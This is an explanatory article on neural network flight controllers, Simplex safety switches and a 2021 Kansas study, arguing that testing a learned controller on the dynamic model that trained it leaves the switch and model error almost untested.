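# Why neural network flight controllers look stable when simulated on the dynamics they were trained on

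## Learned flight controllers, safety switches and flight simulators

A neural network flight controller is a trained network that turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands for its engine and control surfaces. Engineers usually train it on a dynamic model, a set of equations that predict how the aircraft's state will change from its current state and the control inputs. They then test it in a simulator that runs the same equations, or nearly the same. Because the network is hard to analyse, they may add a simpler backup controller and a safety switch, which selects at each step which of the two controls the aircraft. When the simulator matches the training model this closely, the network rarely errs, as engineers working on a small fixed-wing aircraft found in 2021. The switch then rarely needs to act, so a long run of uneventful simulated flights can leave it almost untested.

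### The dynamic model

An aircraft's state is the list of numbers from which one can predict its motion a moment later. Shukla (2020), in *Learning and Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used sixteen for the Skyhunter, an 8.4-pound foam aircraft with a wingspan of about six feet: airspeed, angle of attack (the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft in the vertical plane), sideslip angle (its sideways counterpart), roll, pitch and heading angles, three rates of rotation, three coordinates of position, and the actual settings of the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder. The state includes these four settings because motors and servos lag behind their commands. The control inputs are the four commands. The throttle sets thrust, the elevator pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons roll the aircraft and the rudder swings the nose sideways. Heidlauf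 et al., in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, list the same four main inputs for a fighter.

A rigid body can move along three axes and turn about three, so engineers speak of six-degree-of-freedom equations. The one for forward speed, written in axes fixed to the aircraft, reads

v_x' = (T + F_x)/m + g_x + r·v_y − q·v_z

where the prime marks a rate of change, T is thrust, F_x the aerodynamic force along the aircraft's long axis, m the mass, g_x the part of gravity that acts along that axis, v_y and v_z the sideways and downward speeds, and r and q the yaw and pitch rates. The last two terms appear because the axes turn with the aircraft. Nobody disputes the mechanics here. The uncertain quantity is F_x, along with the other aerodynamic forces and moments, because the model has to estimate what the air does. It computes lift, for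 example, as dynamic pressure times wing area times a coefficient, and builds the coefficient from a baseline plus terms proportional to how far the angle of attack, pitch rate, airspeed and elevator have moved from a reference flight condition.

Some of the constants in those terms are measured and others are estimated. Shukla's group swung the Skyhunter as a pendulum to find its moments of inertia and ran its motor in a propulsion laboratory to find its static thrust. The group estimated the aerodynamic constants with design software, which used the aircraft's geometry and a database of earlier aircraft, and then adjusted them until the model agreed with large portions of each recorded flight. Shukla calls the result an engineering-level model of low fidelity.

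For designing controllers, engineers often simplify further. They pick a trim point, a steady condition in which the forces balance, and approximate the motion near it by

x' = Ax + Bu

Here x is the departure of the state from trim, u the departure of the controls, and A and B are matrices of constants. The Skyhunter's trim point is level flight at 50.63 feet per second with the throttle at 63.2 percent. Near it the motion splits into a longitudinal half (airspeed, angle of attack, pitch angle and pitch rate, which throttle and elevator control) and a lateral half (sideslip, roll angle, roll rate and yaw rate, which ailerons and rudder control). One row of the longitudinal model gives the pitch acceleration:

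q' = 0.022V − 14.69α + 0.005θ − 2.71q + 0.27δ_t − 19.48δ_e

with V for airspeed, α for angle of attack, θ for pitch angle, and δ_t and δ_e for throttle and elevator. An extra degree of angle of attack therefore pushes the nose down at about 14.7 degrees per second squared, which is the aircraft's natural tendency to right itself, and a degree of elevator has an effect of about 19.5. The approximation holds only for small departures from trim. In a steep climb, or near a stall, where the wing meets the air at too large an angle to keep producing lift, the same constants can be badly wrong.

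### Feedback, stability and the linear quadratic regulator

A controller that reads the state and computes its commands from it closes a loop: the commands change the state, and the new state changes the commands. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is about the simplest useful version. Its rule is

u = −Kx

where K is a table of gains, each fixing how strongly one state variable acts on one control. The Skyhunter's lateral regulator has eight gains, and each has a plain physical meaning, such as the amount of aileron per unit of roll rate. To choose them the engineer writes down a cost, J = ∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, in which the matrix Q penalises departures from trim and R penalises control effort. For a given A and B, the theory then yields the K that makes J smallest. Q and R remain matters of judgement. For the F-16, Heidlauf et al. adjusted them until the loop had the frequency response they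 wanted.

Putting the rule into the linear model gives x' = (A − BK)x. Every solution is a mixture of terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where the numbers λ, called poles, are the eigenvalues of A − BK. If all the poles have negative real parts, every disturbance dies away and the closed loop is stable, which is why the regulator is useful as a backup. Shukla computed lateral poles of −10.31, −0.614 and the pair −2.05 ± 5.96i. The term for −10.31 fades within a few tenths of a second, while the term for −0.614 takes several seconds. The pair describes a side-to-side sway with a period of about one second, and the regulator raised its damping ratio from 0.174 to 0.325.

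So a short calculation shows whether the linear model is stable from every starting state. That result does not establish whether an aircraft with different true values of A and B is stable, because its poles are different.

A neural network controller replaces −Kx with a nonlinear function. Shukla's first network had sixteen inputs, a layer of 35 artificial neurons and four outputs, for a total of 739 adjustable numbers, none with a meaning as plain as "aileron per unit of roll rate". There is no single matrix whose poles determine whether the loop is stable, so engineers rely instead on testing the network in simulation.

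### Two ways to train a network to fly

In imitation learning, an engineer records what a working autopilot commands in each state as it flies a simulated aircraft, then trains a network to match those commands. Shukla's first imitation network lost control after 16 seconds of simulated flight, although training had driven its average error close to zero. Each small error moved the aircraft slightly off the recorded path, into states for which the network had no examples, where it made larger errors.

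His remedy was a version of DAgger (short for data aggregation), an algorithm that lets the network fly the simulated aircraft during training. For each state the network reaches, the algorithm computes the command the expert autopilot would have given, adds the state and command to the training data, and trains the network again. After 753 rounds and about nine hours, the network could circle a four-waypoint course indefinitely in simulation. Engineers use the dynamic model to design the expert, and the algorithm uses the same model to compute where each of the network's commands leads, which determines the states for which the network is given a correct answer.

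Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network issues a command, the simulator returns the next state together with a reward (a score computed from the state and the controls), and training favours commands that bring a high total reward over time. Shukla's algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, trains two networks side by side. The actor, written μ, is the one that will fly. The critic estimates the long-run reward of giving command a in state s, using the relation

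Q(s, a) = r + γ·Q(s_next, μ(s_next))

where r is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. (This Q is unrelated to the regulator's weighting matrix.) Training shifts the actor's weights in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, with random noise added to the commands so that the actor also meets the results of actions it would not have chosen.

The dynamic model computes s_next, so all of the network's training experience comes from it. For the Skyhunter, this was the linear model, and each episode started from a small random departure from trim. Shukla later retrained a controller on recorded flight data instead of the model's output, but started from a network already trained on the model.

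### The Simplex architecture

The safety switches that now guard learned controllers began as a way to install new software in running machinery. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. At Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that operators could upgrade a system while it ran, even if the new software had faults. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction, while audience members rewrote the control program and added any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the pendulum's control but could not make it worse. *The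 simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) examines the control questions the architecture raises and applies it to a machine for making semiconductors.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". One often cannot tell whether a complicated controller's command is correct, but it is enough to know that a simple controller can still stabilise the system from the state the command leads to. The switch rejects commands that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary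 one can stabilise.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, describe the modern form with a reinforcement-learning controller, in their case for a delivery robot. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller may be as complicated as its designers like and carries no guarantee. Here it is the neural network.
- The backup controller is simple enough to analyse, and its designers know the states from which it can stabilise the vehicle. An LQR is a common choice for aircraft.
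- The safety switch predicts the state one step ahead under the network's proposed command. If that state lies in the safe zone, the set of states in which the backup controller is taken to keep the vehicle safe, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Once the backup controller takes over, it keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, before the network may resume, because rapid switching can destabilise a vehicle even when each controller is stable by itself. Jäger and colleagues also stress that any guarantee for the backup controller depends on assumptions, such as those of a linear approximation, and that the switch has to act before the vehicle reaches states where those assumptions fail.

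The safe zone is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot brake in time. If the maximum deceleration is one unit, a car approaching the wall at speed v from distance d is safe only while v² ≤ 2d. A switch that waits for a visible violation acts too late, so it must predict violations using its own dynamic model.

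Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and overriding it before it becomes unsafe. Simplex is one form of it and switches between controllers, while other forms adjust the command smoothly. The main controller can also be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, completing the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a success for runtime assurance, but they warn that safety guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real vehicle deviates significantly from that model.

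### Software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and flight

Engineers test flight controllers in three settings, only one of which involves real air. In a software simulation, the controller and the dynamic model both run on an ordinary computer, as fast as the computer allows. Shukla's simulator ran 500 seconds of flight in 0.8 seconds, which makes very large numbers of trials practical.

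Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs the controller on the computer that will fly the aircraft. On the Skyhunter, this is a small board that runs the whole autopilot and connects to a second board that handles the sensors and servos. A program on the flight computer integrates the six-degree-of-freedom equations and publishes a new state twenty times a second. The autopilot reads that state and sends commands that move the real control surfaces on the bench, but their movement doesn't affect the simulated flight because the equations use their own model of the servos. The test can expose a computer that is too slow, a wiring fault, a lost message or a unit conversion mistake, but not an error in the aerodynamic constants, because the simulation uses the same constants as before. To switch to flight mode, the software disables the simulation program and takes the state from the sensors, so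 the real atmosphere then determines the effect of each command.

Shukla's own LQR autopilot shows how much that change can matter. He tested it in 100,000 software simulations, which all used the same equations and differed only in their random starting speed, attitude, rotation and position. It stayed within every limit in 99,690 of them. Its poles were all stable, and it also went through rigorous hardware-in-the-loop tests. But when the pilot engaged it on the real Skyhunter with the same gains, the aircraft immediately began to oscillate in both roll and pitch. Shukla concluded that the model was probably inaccurate, or else that the regulator could not tolerate effects the model left out. He retuned the autopilot from the ground during the flight, cutting the gain from roll rate to aileron by 87 percent and the gain from pitch angle to elevator by 80 percent before the aircraft settled.

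## The 2021 aircraft study in which the switch had little to do

The University of Kansas laboratory where Shukla worked now had a regulator and a neural network, but could calculate the stability of only the regulator. In *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021) put both on one flight computer with a safety switch between them. Ratan Lal and Pavithra Prabhakar, of Kansas State University, brought methods from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as specified. Aaron McKinnis, Dustin Hauptman and Shawn Keshmiri worked in aerospace at the University of Kansas.

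The team combined the two controllers so that the network could keep learning in real flight, where gusts and forces missing from the model act on the aircraft. But a network that is still learning may issue a command that stalls the aircraft or overloads its structure. The switch therefore had to keep the aircraft safe while leaving the network in control for as long as possible. The team judged each version of the switch by how much of the time the network flew, so a switch that seldom acted counted as a success.

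### The two controllers and the safe zone

The backup is a pair of linear quadratic regulators, one for longitudinal motion and one for lateral motion. The team adapted the network from one that the Kansas group had already flown on a real aircraft. Its inputs are the errors between the aircraft's present and desired states, and its outputs are control settings. It is meant to keep the aircraft on a straight line at constant altitude with the wings level. Lal and colleagues treat the network as a black box, so the switch checks each command without using any information about how the network computed it.

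Lal and colleagues define safety as the aircraft never stalling while the regulator flies it. They say aircraft motion is too complex for anyone to find exact limits for stalls, spirals and structural damage, so experts defined the safe zone S by using data from earlier flights in which nothing had gone wrong to set a range for each of the eight state variables. Converted from radians, the limits are ±5 degrees for angle of attack, ±7 for sideslip, ±15 for pitch and ±45 for roll. The maximum rates are 15 degrees per second in pitch, 20 in yaw and 50 in roll. Airspeed ranges from −15 to +15 feet per second, so these numbers must be departures from the trim condition.

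Lal and colleagues call this zone conservative, and in one respect it is, because the aircraft might also have been safe beyond the range it flew without trouble. However, the limits apply to each variable separately, so the zone also contains every combination of values within them, such as the highest angle of attack with the lowest airspeed and fastest pitch rate. The aircraft may never have flown many of those combinations.

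### Checking one step ahead

At every sample time, both controllers compute a command, and the switch applies the usual Simplex test, which predicts the next state under the network's command. There is no dwell time, so the network can regain control one step after losing it. Lal and colleagues don't give the formula for the prediction, but the only equations of motion they give are linear, x' = Ax + Bu.

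They state that this procedure keeps the aircraft inside S at all times. That can't be true in the corners of the zone. An aircraft that has banked 45 degrees and is rolling further at 50 degrees per second is within both limits, but its roll angle will exceed 45 degrees a moment later whatever either controller commands, because the ailerons need time to change the roll rate. The regulator may well bring the aircraft back before any harm is done. It is easier to guarantee that the aircraft will return within a set time than that it will never leave, and the larger zone that Lal and colleagues go on to build relies on a guarantee of return.

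### The recoverable zone

A small safe zone makes for a restrictive switch, which takes control from the network whenever the aircraft is about to cross a limit, even if the regulator could easily bring it back. The recoverable zone S′ adds the states from which the regulator can return the aircraft to S within a time T, called the time horizon. With the regulator in command, the linear model becomes x' = Cx, where C = A − BK, and a state x moves to e^(Ct)x after time t. The definition is

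S′ = { x : e^(Ct)x lies in S for some t between 0 and T }

Mathematicians call this a backward reachable set because it contains all the states that lead to a target. One computes it by running the motion in reverse. If the regulator takes x to a state s in the safe zone S after time t, then x = e^(−Ct)s. So the states that can reach S within T are exactly those that the reversed system, x' = −Cx, reaches from S within T. This is the first of the paper's two theorems.

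Suppose the regulator makes a single error, x, shrink according to x' = −2x, and the safe zone is every x between −1 and 1. In 0.35 units of time the error falls by a factor of e^0.7, or about 2, so an error of 2 returns to the safe zone just in time. The recoverable zone is therefore about twice as wide as the safe zone. In an aircraft, the widening differs by direction. Shukla's lateral regulator had one pole at −10.31 and another at −0.614. With a horizon of 0.35 seconds, the recoverable zone would be about 37 times as wide as the safe zone in the fast pole's direction, but only 24 percent wider in the slow pole's. A 37-fold stretch would also carry the zone far beyond the small departures for which a linear model is a fair approximation.

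The exact shape of S′ is hard to find because the calculation has to cover all eight variables and every instant from 0 to T. The boundary depends on exponentials of t, and Lal and colleagues say that no known algorithm solves constraints of that kind, so they had to approximate. They needed an under-approximation, a set that lies entirely inside the true one, which reduces the network's flying time but is safe. A set that is too large would contain states from which the regulator can't get back in time, and the switch would let the network fly into them.

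Their method is to consider only certain instants. For a single value of t, e^(−Ct) is an ordinary table of numbers, and multiplying the safe zone by it gives a stretched and slanted copy of that zone. They compute one copy for each of the times 0, r, 2r and so on up to T, and take the union:

Approx(S) = S ∪ e^(−Cr)S ∪ e^(−2Cr)S ∪ … ∪ e^(−CT)S

Under the linear model, every state in this union is back in S at one of the sampled times, so none is included by mistake (the second theorem). The union misses only states whose path crosses S between two sampled times but is outside S at every sampled time, and this loss shrinks as the time step r does. The team used a step of 0.05, which gives two copies of the safe zone for a horizon of 0.05 and eight for a horizon of 0.35. The union is computed before the flight, so the switch then only has to check whether a predicted state is in it.

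An earlier Simplex design by Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha (2014) also used reachable sets, but worked forward from known starting states and over-approximated. Over-approximation is the cautious choice for checking whether a vehicle might reach danger, since it leaves out no possible path, while under-approximation is the cautious choice for checking whether the vehicle is sure to get back.

### A course with sharp turns

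To try the design, Lal and colleagues ran both controllers and the switch in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, again with the six-degree-of-freedom equations.

In the simulation, the network controllers were, according to the paper, "very stable due to being trained with similar dynamic models" to those that drove the simulation. The switch was therefore unlikely to act, since it would classify none of the network's commands as unsafe. This was especially true for grids and racetracks, the patterns that make up most of the test flying. On a racetrack, the aircraft flies two long straight legs joined by gentle turns, and a network trained to hold a straight line at constant altitude has few large errors to correct.

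The team drew an oddly shaped course with several sharp turns, meant to bring the aircraft into states it had not visited before. At a sharp corner, the desired direction changes instantly while the aircraft is still flying in the old one, so the errors fed to the network jump. The team flew about one lap for each of four time horizons and counted how many control steps each controller was in command for.

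| Time horizon T | Steps flown by the network | Steps flown by the regulator | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,181 | 220 | 6.5% |
| 0.15 | 3,269 | 132 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 3,295 | 106 | 3.1% |
| 0.35 | 3,345 | 56 | 1.6% |

Every run lasted 3,401 steps. At the longest horizon, the network flew without interruption from about step 1,500 to step 3,000, which it had not done at a horizon of 0.25. Lal and colleagues conclude that the design gives the network ample time to learn while keeping the flight safe, but they report no training during these laps.

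The paper gives no unit for the horizons. Shukla's hardware-in-the-loop simulation updated the state twenty times a second. If this simulation did the same and the horizons are in seconds, then 0.05 is a single update and a lap took about 170 seconds. The regulator would have flown for 11 seconds of the first lap and less than 3 seconds of the last, and the experiment would have lasted a little over 11 minutes.

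### How much the counts can bear

The results support the claim that most interested Lal and colleagues, that a larger recoverable zone leaves the network in control for longer. The regulator's share fell by three quarters between the shortest horizon and the longest. The switch tolerated more on the later laps, but as far as anyone can tell, the network flew no better. A larger recoverable zone makes the design more useful, but it also gives testers fewer chances to observe the switch at work.

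Those occasions are hard to count from the published figures. A demand, an occasion on which the switch ought to act, may last for one step or many, so 56 steps could be 56 separate demands or a single long one at one corner. Lal and colleagues also don't report a lap on which the network flew alone, so it's impossible to know whether the aircraft would have stalled without the switch or whether the network would have completed each turn safely a little way outside the zone. Nor do they report a lap with the original safe zone and no extension, which would have shown the full loss of performance from the conservative limits.

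The remark about stability matters most for validating such controllers, but it has the least measurement behind it. Lal and colleagues do not report how often the switch acted on a grid or a racetrack. They say it was unlikely to act on such patterns, which is weaker evidence than reporting that they flew them and it never did. The remark is still worth taking seriously because they had worked with the system and changed their experiment for this reason. They also had no obvious motive to volunteer that their first choice of test would have been uninformative.

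Their explanation is plausible too, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The switch could have been idle on ordinary patterns because the simulator's dynamics resembled those used in training, or because a racetrack is easy to fly and would keep almost any competent controller well within 45 degrees of roll. Telling these apart would require flying both the racetrack and the sharp course with the original dynamics and with altered ones. Lal and colleagues published counts for the sharp course with the original dynamics, which show that a harder course can trigger the switch even when the dynamics stay the same. Similarity between the models alone therefore doesn't make the network safe everywhere. How often the switch would act on an easy course with different dynamics remained unknown.

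Lal and colleagues describe the training and simulation models as "similar", not identical, and don't say how they differed. If the training followed Shukla's reinforcement-learning runs, the network learned on the linear approximation and then flew on the full six-degree-of-freedom equations, with both based on the same estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The difference between two such models is small near trim and grows as the aircraft moves away from it. The sharp turns may therefore have exposed the network and the switch's prediction to somewhat more model error than a racetrack would. Lal and colleagues did not report how far the predicted states differed from the simulated ones, so the size of this error is unknown.

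The sharp turns could not change how the aircraft responded to its controls. An elevator deflection had the same effect in the simulator throughout the experiment, and the team had used closely related equations to design the regulator and compute the recoverable zone. When the switch predicted that a command would keep the aircraft inside the zone, the prediction was therefore likely to be correct. The laps tested whether the switch catches a bad command when its predictions are good. Predictions from such a model can be poor for a real aircraft. Shukla's regulator, for example, began to oscillate as soon as the pilot engaged it on the real Skyhunter.

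### Delays and missing sensors

Lal and colleagues describe practical difficulties that all concern the switch's information about the aircraft. One is delay. If the switch works from an old state, it may classify the aircraft as safe when it no longer is and leave the network in command too long, which could lose the aircraft. At the zone's roll-rate limit of 50 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls 5 degrees during a delay of a tenth of a second, a ninth of the roll allowed. The team rewrote code from Python into C++, a faster language, and ran parts of it in parallel to cut the delay.

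Inexpensive aircraft carry no sensor for angle of attack or sideslip. These are two of the eight variables that define the safe zone, and angle of attack determines whether the wing stalls. The usual substitute is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state from a dynamic model and then corrects the prediction with available measurements. Lal and colleagues warn that when a large disturbance pushes the aircraft away from trim, the filter's estimates can diverge very rapidly from the true state and give the switch false information. The estimates are therefore most likely to be wrong during large disturbances, when the switch matters most.

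Cheap sensors also add noise and bias to the variables that the aircraft does measure, and either could let it drift into an uncontrollable state without triggering the switch or alerting the operator. Low-pass filtering, which smooths out rapid fluctuations, reduces the noise but adds delay.

The four laps were easier in this respect because both controllers took the state from the simulation's dynamic model, which supplies angle of attack and sideslip directly. Late or false information would still be hard to detect from a count of interventions, because when the switch misses a demand, the network stays in command and the step is counted as one the network flew. A low count for the regulator can mean either that the network rarely erred or that the switch rarely detected its errors.

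### The flight tests that were to follow

The paper ends with a plan for real flight tests, and Prabhakar and Keshmiri already had a project that called for them. *Pavithra Prabhakar to lead on NASA grant to design certifiable, intelligent aerospace* (Rankin, 2020) reports that NASA had given a team of Kansas researchers $750,000 to develop autopilots that combine learned and traditional controllers, and that the University of Kansas members were to test them on real aircraft. The project's abstract, *Evolving and Certifiable Autopilot for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, published by SBIR (Small Business Innovation Research, a US government funding programme), proposes a monitor that hands control to a conventional autopilot when needed, as well as ground and flight tests on a purpose-built modular aircraft.

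No published flight of this switch has been found. The selected publications in Keshmiri's curriculum vitae (2026), which run to August 2026, include many flight tests, but none has the switch or its recoverable zone in its title. This suggests that no such flight was published but does not prove it, because the list is selective and a flight could be described under another title or in a student's thesis. McKinnis completed a doctorate with Keshmiri in 2023.

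The same list includes later work on related problems. In 2024 Clough, Carlson and Keshmiri compared Kalman filters for estimating the airflow around small aircraft, the estimate that the 2021 switch lacked. In 2026 Xu, Marshall, Powers and Keshmiri had a paper in press on a flight test of a collision-avoidance method. The method uses control barrier functions, which adjust a vehicle's commands to keep it out of forbidden states without a second controller taking over.

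## Why a controller looks stable on the model that trained it

Lal and colleagues wrote that their switch stayed idle because the networks had trained on dynamics similar to the simulator's. This explanation holds up, and it depends on which mistakes a simulator can produce.

### What training removes and what it leaves

A command can be bad either because the network learned poorly, so that the command is wrong even according to the equations it trained on, or because the network learned well from equations that are wrong about the aircraft. From state x and command u, the dynamic model computes the next state f̂(x, u), while the aircraft actually reaches f(x, u). The difference between the two is the model error.

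Whenever a command leads to a bad state under f̂, the simulated score falls and the training algorithm adjusts the controller's weights to make such commands less likely. After enough rounds, the controller rarely gives commands that lead to bad states under f̂, at least in the states that training visits often.

A controller that makes few mistakes stays near its target, so late in training the simulated aircraft spends nearly all its time in a small region of states. Most of the training data at that stage comes from there. If engineers test the trained network in the same simulator from similar starting states, the aircraft returns to that region, and the test largely repeats the last stage of training. A same-model test is a test of this kind, run on dynamics identical or nearly identical to those used in training.

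In such a test the model error is zero by construction, because the simulator computes every next state with f̂. Compared with f̂, the real aircraft may have an extra delay between sensor and control surface, a servo that lags more, or an elevator that is 10 percent more powerful. None of these can appear in the simulation, however long it runs, unless someone has written them into f̂. The one exception is the computing delay that a hardware-in-the-loop test adds.

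The switch's predictions also come from f̂, or from a simplified version of it, so the test will hardly ever include the most important case, in which the switch lets through a command that then takes the aircraft out of the safe zone. Sharp corners like those in Kansas do produce demands, but these reveal gaps in what the network has learned and give almost no information about errors in the model.

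### A worked example with one state variable

A system with a single state variable is enough to show all of this. Let x be an error, such as the distance from the desired altitude in some convenient unit, and let the dynamic model be

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.5u(k)

where k counts time steps. Without control, the error grows by 10 percent a step. The 0.5 is the control effectiveness, the amount by which one unit of command changes the next state. Suppose training arrives at the rule u = −2x. On the model, the loop becomes

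x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 1.0x(k) = 0.1x(k)

so nine tenths of any error disappear in one step.

If gusts also shift x by at most 0.2 at each step, and x starts at 0.3, the next error is at most 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.23, and no later error can be larger than that. If the safe zone is every x between −1 and 1, the switch will never act, however long the test lasts. Gusts without a fixed limit would make little difference. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 1 would be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

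Suppose the real plant (the engineers' word for the system under control) differs from the model in two ways. Each command takes effect one step late, and the control effectiveness is 0.55, which is 10 percent more than the model assumes. With the same controller,

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.55u(k−1) = 1.1x(k) − 1.1x(k−1)

The plant now receives each correction one step late. By then the error has sometimes changed sign, and the correction makes it worse. If the error has the form zᵏ, then z² − 1.1z + 1.1 = 0. A discrete-time loop is stable only if every root has magnitude less than 1, and both roots here have magnitude √1.1, or about 1.049. The error therefore oscillates with a period of about six steps, and its amplitude grows by about 4.9 percent per step.

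If the error starts again at 0.3, with zero error before that and no gusts, the next values are 0.33, 0.03, −0.33, −0.40, −0.08, 0.35 and 0.47, which would not look alarming. At step 22 the error is −0.997, just inside the limit, and at step 25 it is 1.13, which is outside it.

A switch with a one-step check like the Kansas team's would not prevent this. The damaging command comes at step 23, when the error is −0.66 and the controller commands +1.33. The old model predicts that this will bring the error to −0.07, so the switch approves it. The command takes effect one step late and helps push the error from 0.37 to 1.13. The switch then approves the next command too, because the model predicts an error of 0.11. The model's prediction is always a tenth of the present error, so the switch will not reject a command until the error passes 10, which is ten times the limit. That happens at step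 74.

A switch that also checked the measured error would act at step 25, after the violation. A backup controller with half the gain, u = −x, would then bring the error back inside the limit at the next step, and the swings would die out. So the backup controller was adequate and the failure came from the switch's prediction, which no test on the same model could have shown.

### How much error feedback can absorb

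Feedback exists because models are wrong, and an engineer could fairly object that the example is rigged. A feedback loop corrects the errors it measures, whatever their cause. Without the delay, the example supports this view. If the true control effectiveness is m times the modelled value, the loop is

x(k+1) = (1.1 − m)x(k)

which is stable for every m between 0.1 and 2.1. The controls could be twice as powerful as the model assumes and the error would still die away. With one step of delay, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − m·x(k−1), which is stable only for m between 0.1 and 1. The modelled value sits exactly on the boundary, so there is no margin left for stronger controls.

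The error grows only when both faults are present. Without the delay, the extra 10 percent of effectiveness improves the loop, since 1.1 − 1.1 = 0 and the error vanishes in one step. The delay alone makes the error swing without growing or fading. An engineer who tested one fault at a time could therefore miss the danger.

The learned gain also matters. The table compares three gains, with the tolerated effectiveness as a multiple of the modelled value.

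| Gain | Error left after one step on the model | Largest lasting error with gusts of up to 0.2 | Effectiveness tolerated without delay | Effectiveness tolerated with one step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.09 to 1.91 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

All three controllers keep the simulated error far from 1, so the switch would be idle with any of them. A score that rewards small errors ranks the gain of 2.2 first and the gain of 1.0 last. Their tolerance of extra control effectiveness is in the reverse order, and with one step of delay the gain of 2.2 is unstable even when the modelled effectiveness is exactly right. A penalty on control effort pushes training towards lower gains, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and the simulation doesn't show how large it needs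 to be.

Something similar may happen in real training. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, suspect that a quadrotor network trained without motor lag learned to jump between extreme commands, which motors with lag cannot follow. But not every network trained on simplified dynamics is fragile. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, trained networks on undisturbed dynamics and found that the best of them still worked well in simulated gusts and with partial loss of power in one motor. A fragile network and a robust one can therefore look alike when each is tested only on the model that trained it.

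### Stability margins and Doyle's counterexample

For linear controllers, engineers can calculate this tolerance. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the lag that can be added before the loop becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is a full cycle of oscillation. The delay this allows is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the loop neither amplifies nor weakens a signal. A phase margin of 60 degrees allows a delay of about a tenth of a second if that frequency is 10 radians per second, and half that if it is 20, so a faster controller needs more recent measurements.

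According to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023), the loop of a linear quadratic regulator stays stable if the gain changes by any factor above one half, or if the phase lag grows by less than 60 degrees. This guarantee holds for every linear plant and every valid choice of the cost matrices Q and R. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on it for a controller that suppresses wing rock, a sustained rolling oscillation. The designer gets the same margins at the control inputs for every flight condition without having to prove them again.

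But the guarantee holds only if the controller measures every state variable directly. When a Kalman filter estimates some of them instead, the filter and regulator together form a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for its model. John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins. He gave a counterexample with two state variables, one control and one measurement, in which a suitable choice of weights and noise levels makes the gain margin arbitrarily small. The filter uses the modelled control effectiveness to predict the effect of each command, so when the true value differs, the regulator acts on wrong estimates.

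Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether reinforcement learning would do better on a version of Doyle's problem. The optimal LQG controller for their version becomes unstable if the strength of the plant's response rises by 0.07 percent or falls by 2 percent. They then searched for a controller by trial and improvement, without using the model's structure, adjusting four numbers to raise the score over 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best controller they found scored only 8.3 percent worse than the optimal one, but it became unstable when the plant's response rose by 1.1 percent or fell by 3.7 percent.

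The controller was linear with four adjustable numbers, and Venkataraman and Seiler computed each score exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so the result doesn't show how fragile a typical neural network is. It does show that the fragility comes from the objective and not from the classical design method. Every evaluation used the same plant, on which the winning controller is stable and nearly optimal, so nothing in the search penalised its small stability margins. The winning controller was also a little less fragile than the true optimum, which suggests that a more thorough search would have found a more fragile one. Venkataraman and Seiler addressed this by randomly disturbing the control input during training, which widens the margins but reduces performance somewhat.

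In real flight, the Kansas aircraft would need a Kalman filter to estimate part of its state, so Doyle's result would apply and the 60-degree guarantee wouldn't cover its backup controller, let alone the network. Digital control weakens the guarantee further. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a regulator that works in discrete time steps has no uniform margin even when it measures the whole state. In the paper's example, the loop tolerates a gain increase of less than 2√σ, where σ is the penalty on control effort. For a σ of 0.0001, a 2 percent increase destabilises the loop.

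Lee and colleagues concede that their main example is contrived, but thin margins also occur in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) describes LQG controllers for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. In the paper's calculations, every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

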